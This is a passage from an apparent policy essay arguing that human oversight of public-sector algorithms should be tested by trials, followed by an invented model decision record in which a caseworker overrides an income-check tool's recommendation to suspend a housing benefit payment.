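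A better reply is to accept that human oversight can't always work, and to require by law randomised trials of whether and how it can work for each high-risk use. A comment article in The Parliament Magazine proposed this before the EU adopted the AI Act. Under that proposal, if a system turns out to be biased in ways that oversight can't prevent, nobody should use it in that form. Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval through a public process.

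Green and this reply therefore agree on the main practical point, that an agency should not count human review in a tool's favour until it has tested the two together. The tool should also be accurate enough to justify its use before anyone adds a reviewer. Small agencies may not be able to run their own trials, but those that use the same tool can share one. Until they have results, they should describe their safeguards as unproven.

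### A model decision record

The one-page record below combines the safeguards for a doubtful case. Filling in every field for every case would take too long, so routine cases need only the tool's output, the decision and a reason chosen from a list. In this invented example, a city's software compares claimants' wages with their declared income and recommends suspending a housing benefit payment.

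| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and tool | Housing benefit claim 1187, 12 May. Income-check tool, version 4.2. The tool recommends suspension when recorded wages are at least 20 percent above declared income. |
| First judgment, 10:04 | Continue payment. Evidence of a second job would change my mind. |
| Tool's output, shown at 10:09 | Suspend payment. March wages were 31 percent above declared income. |
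| Evidence outside the tool's inputs | The March payslip includes a one-off payment for last year's unused holiday. Without it, wages match the declared income. |
| Known errors of this tool | One-off payments treated as regular wages: applies here. Wages of another person with the same name: ruled out by the national insurance number. |
| Forced alternative | Continue payment and request the April payslip by 26 May. For: regular wages have not changed. Against: the city may overpay one month's benefit. |
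| Decision and reason, 10:21 | Override. I chose the alternative because the claimant could fall behind on rent if payment stops, while the city can recover an overpayment. |
| Second reviewer, working separately | Suspend payment. The claimant did not answer a request for payslips last year. |
| Final decision | The team leader continued the payment. One unanswered request last year does not show that income has changed. |
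| Recorded dissent | The second reviewer still disagrees and would have set a deadline of 19 May. The team leader will reply in writing by 15 May. |
| Notice to the claimant | Letter of 12 May explains the mismatch, the request for a payslip, and how to correct the wage record or appeal. |
| Follow-up | The caseworker will enter the result by 2 June. The data team will check 50 other cases with one-off payments, including those where staff followed the tool, by 9 June. |
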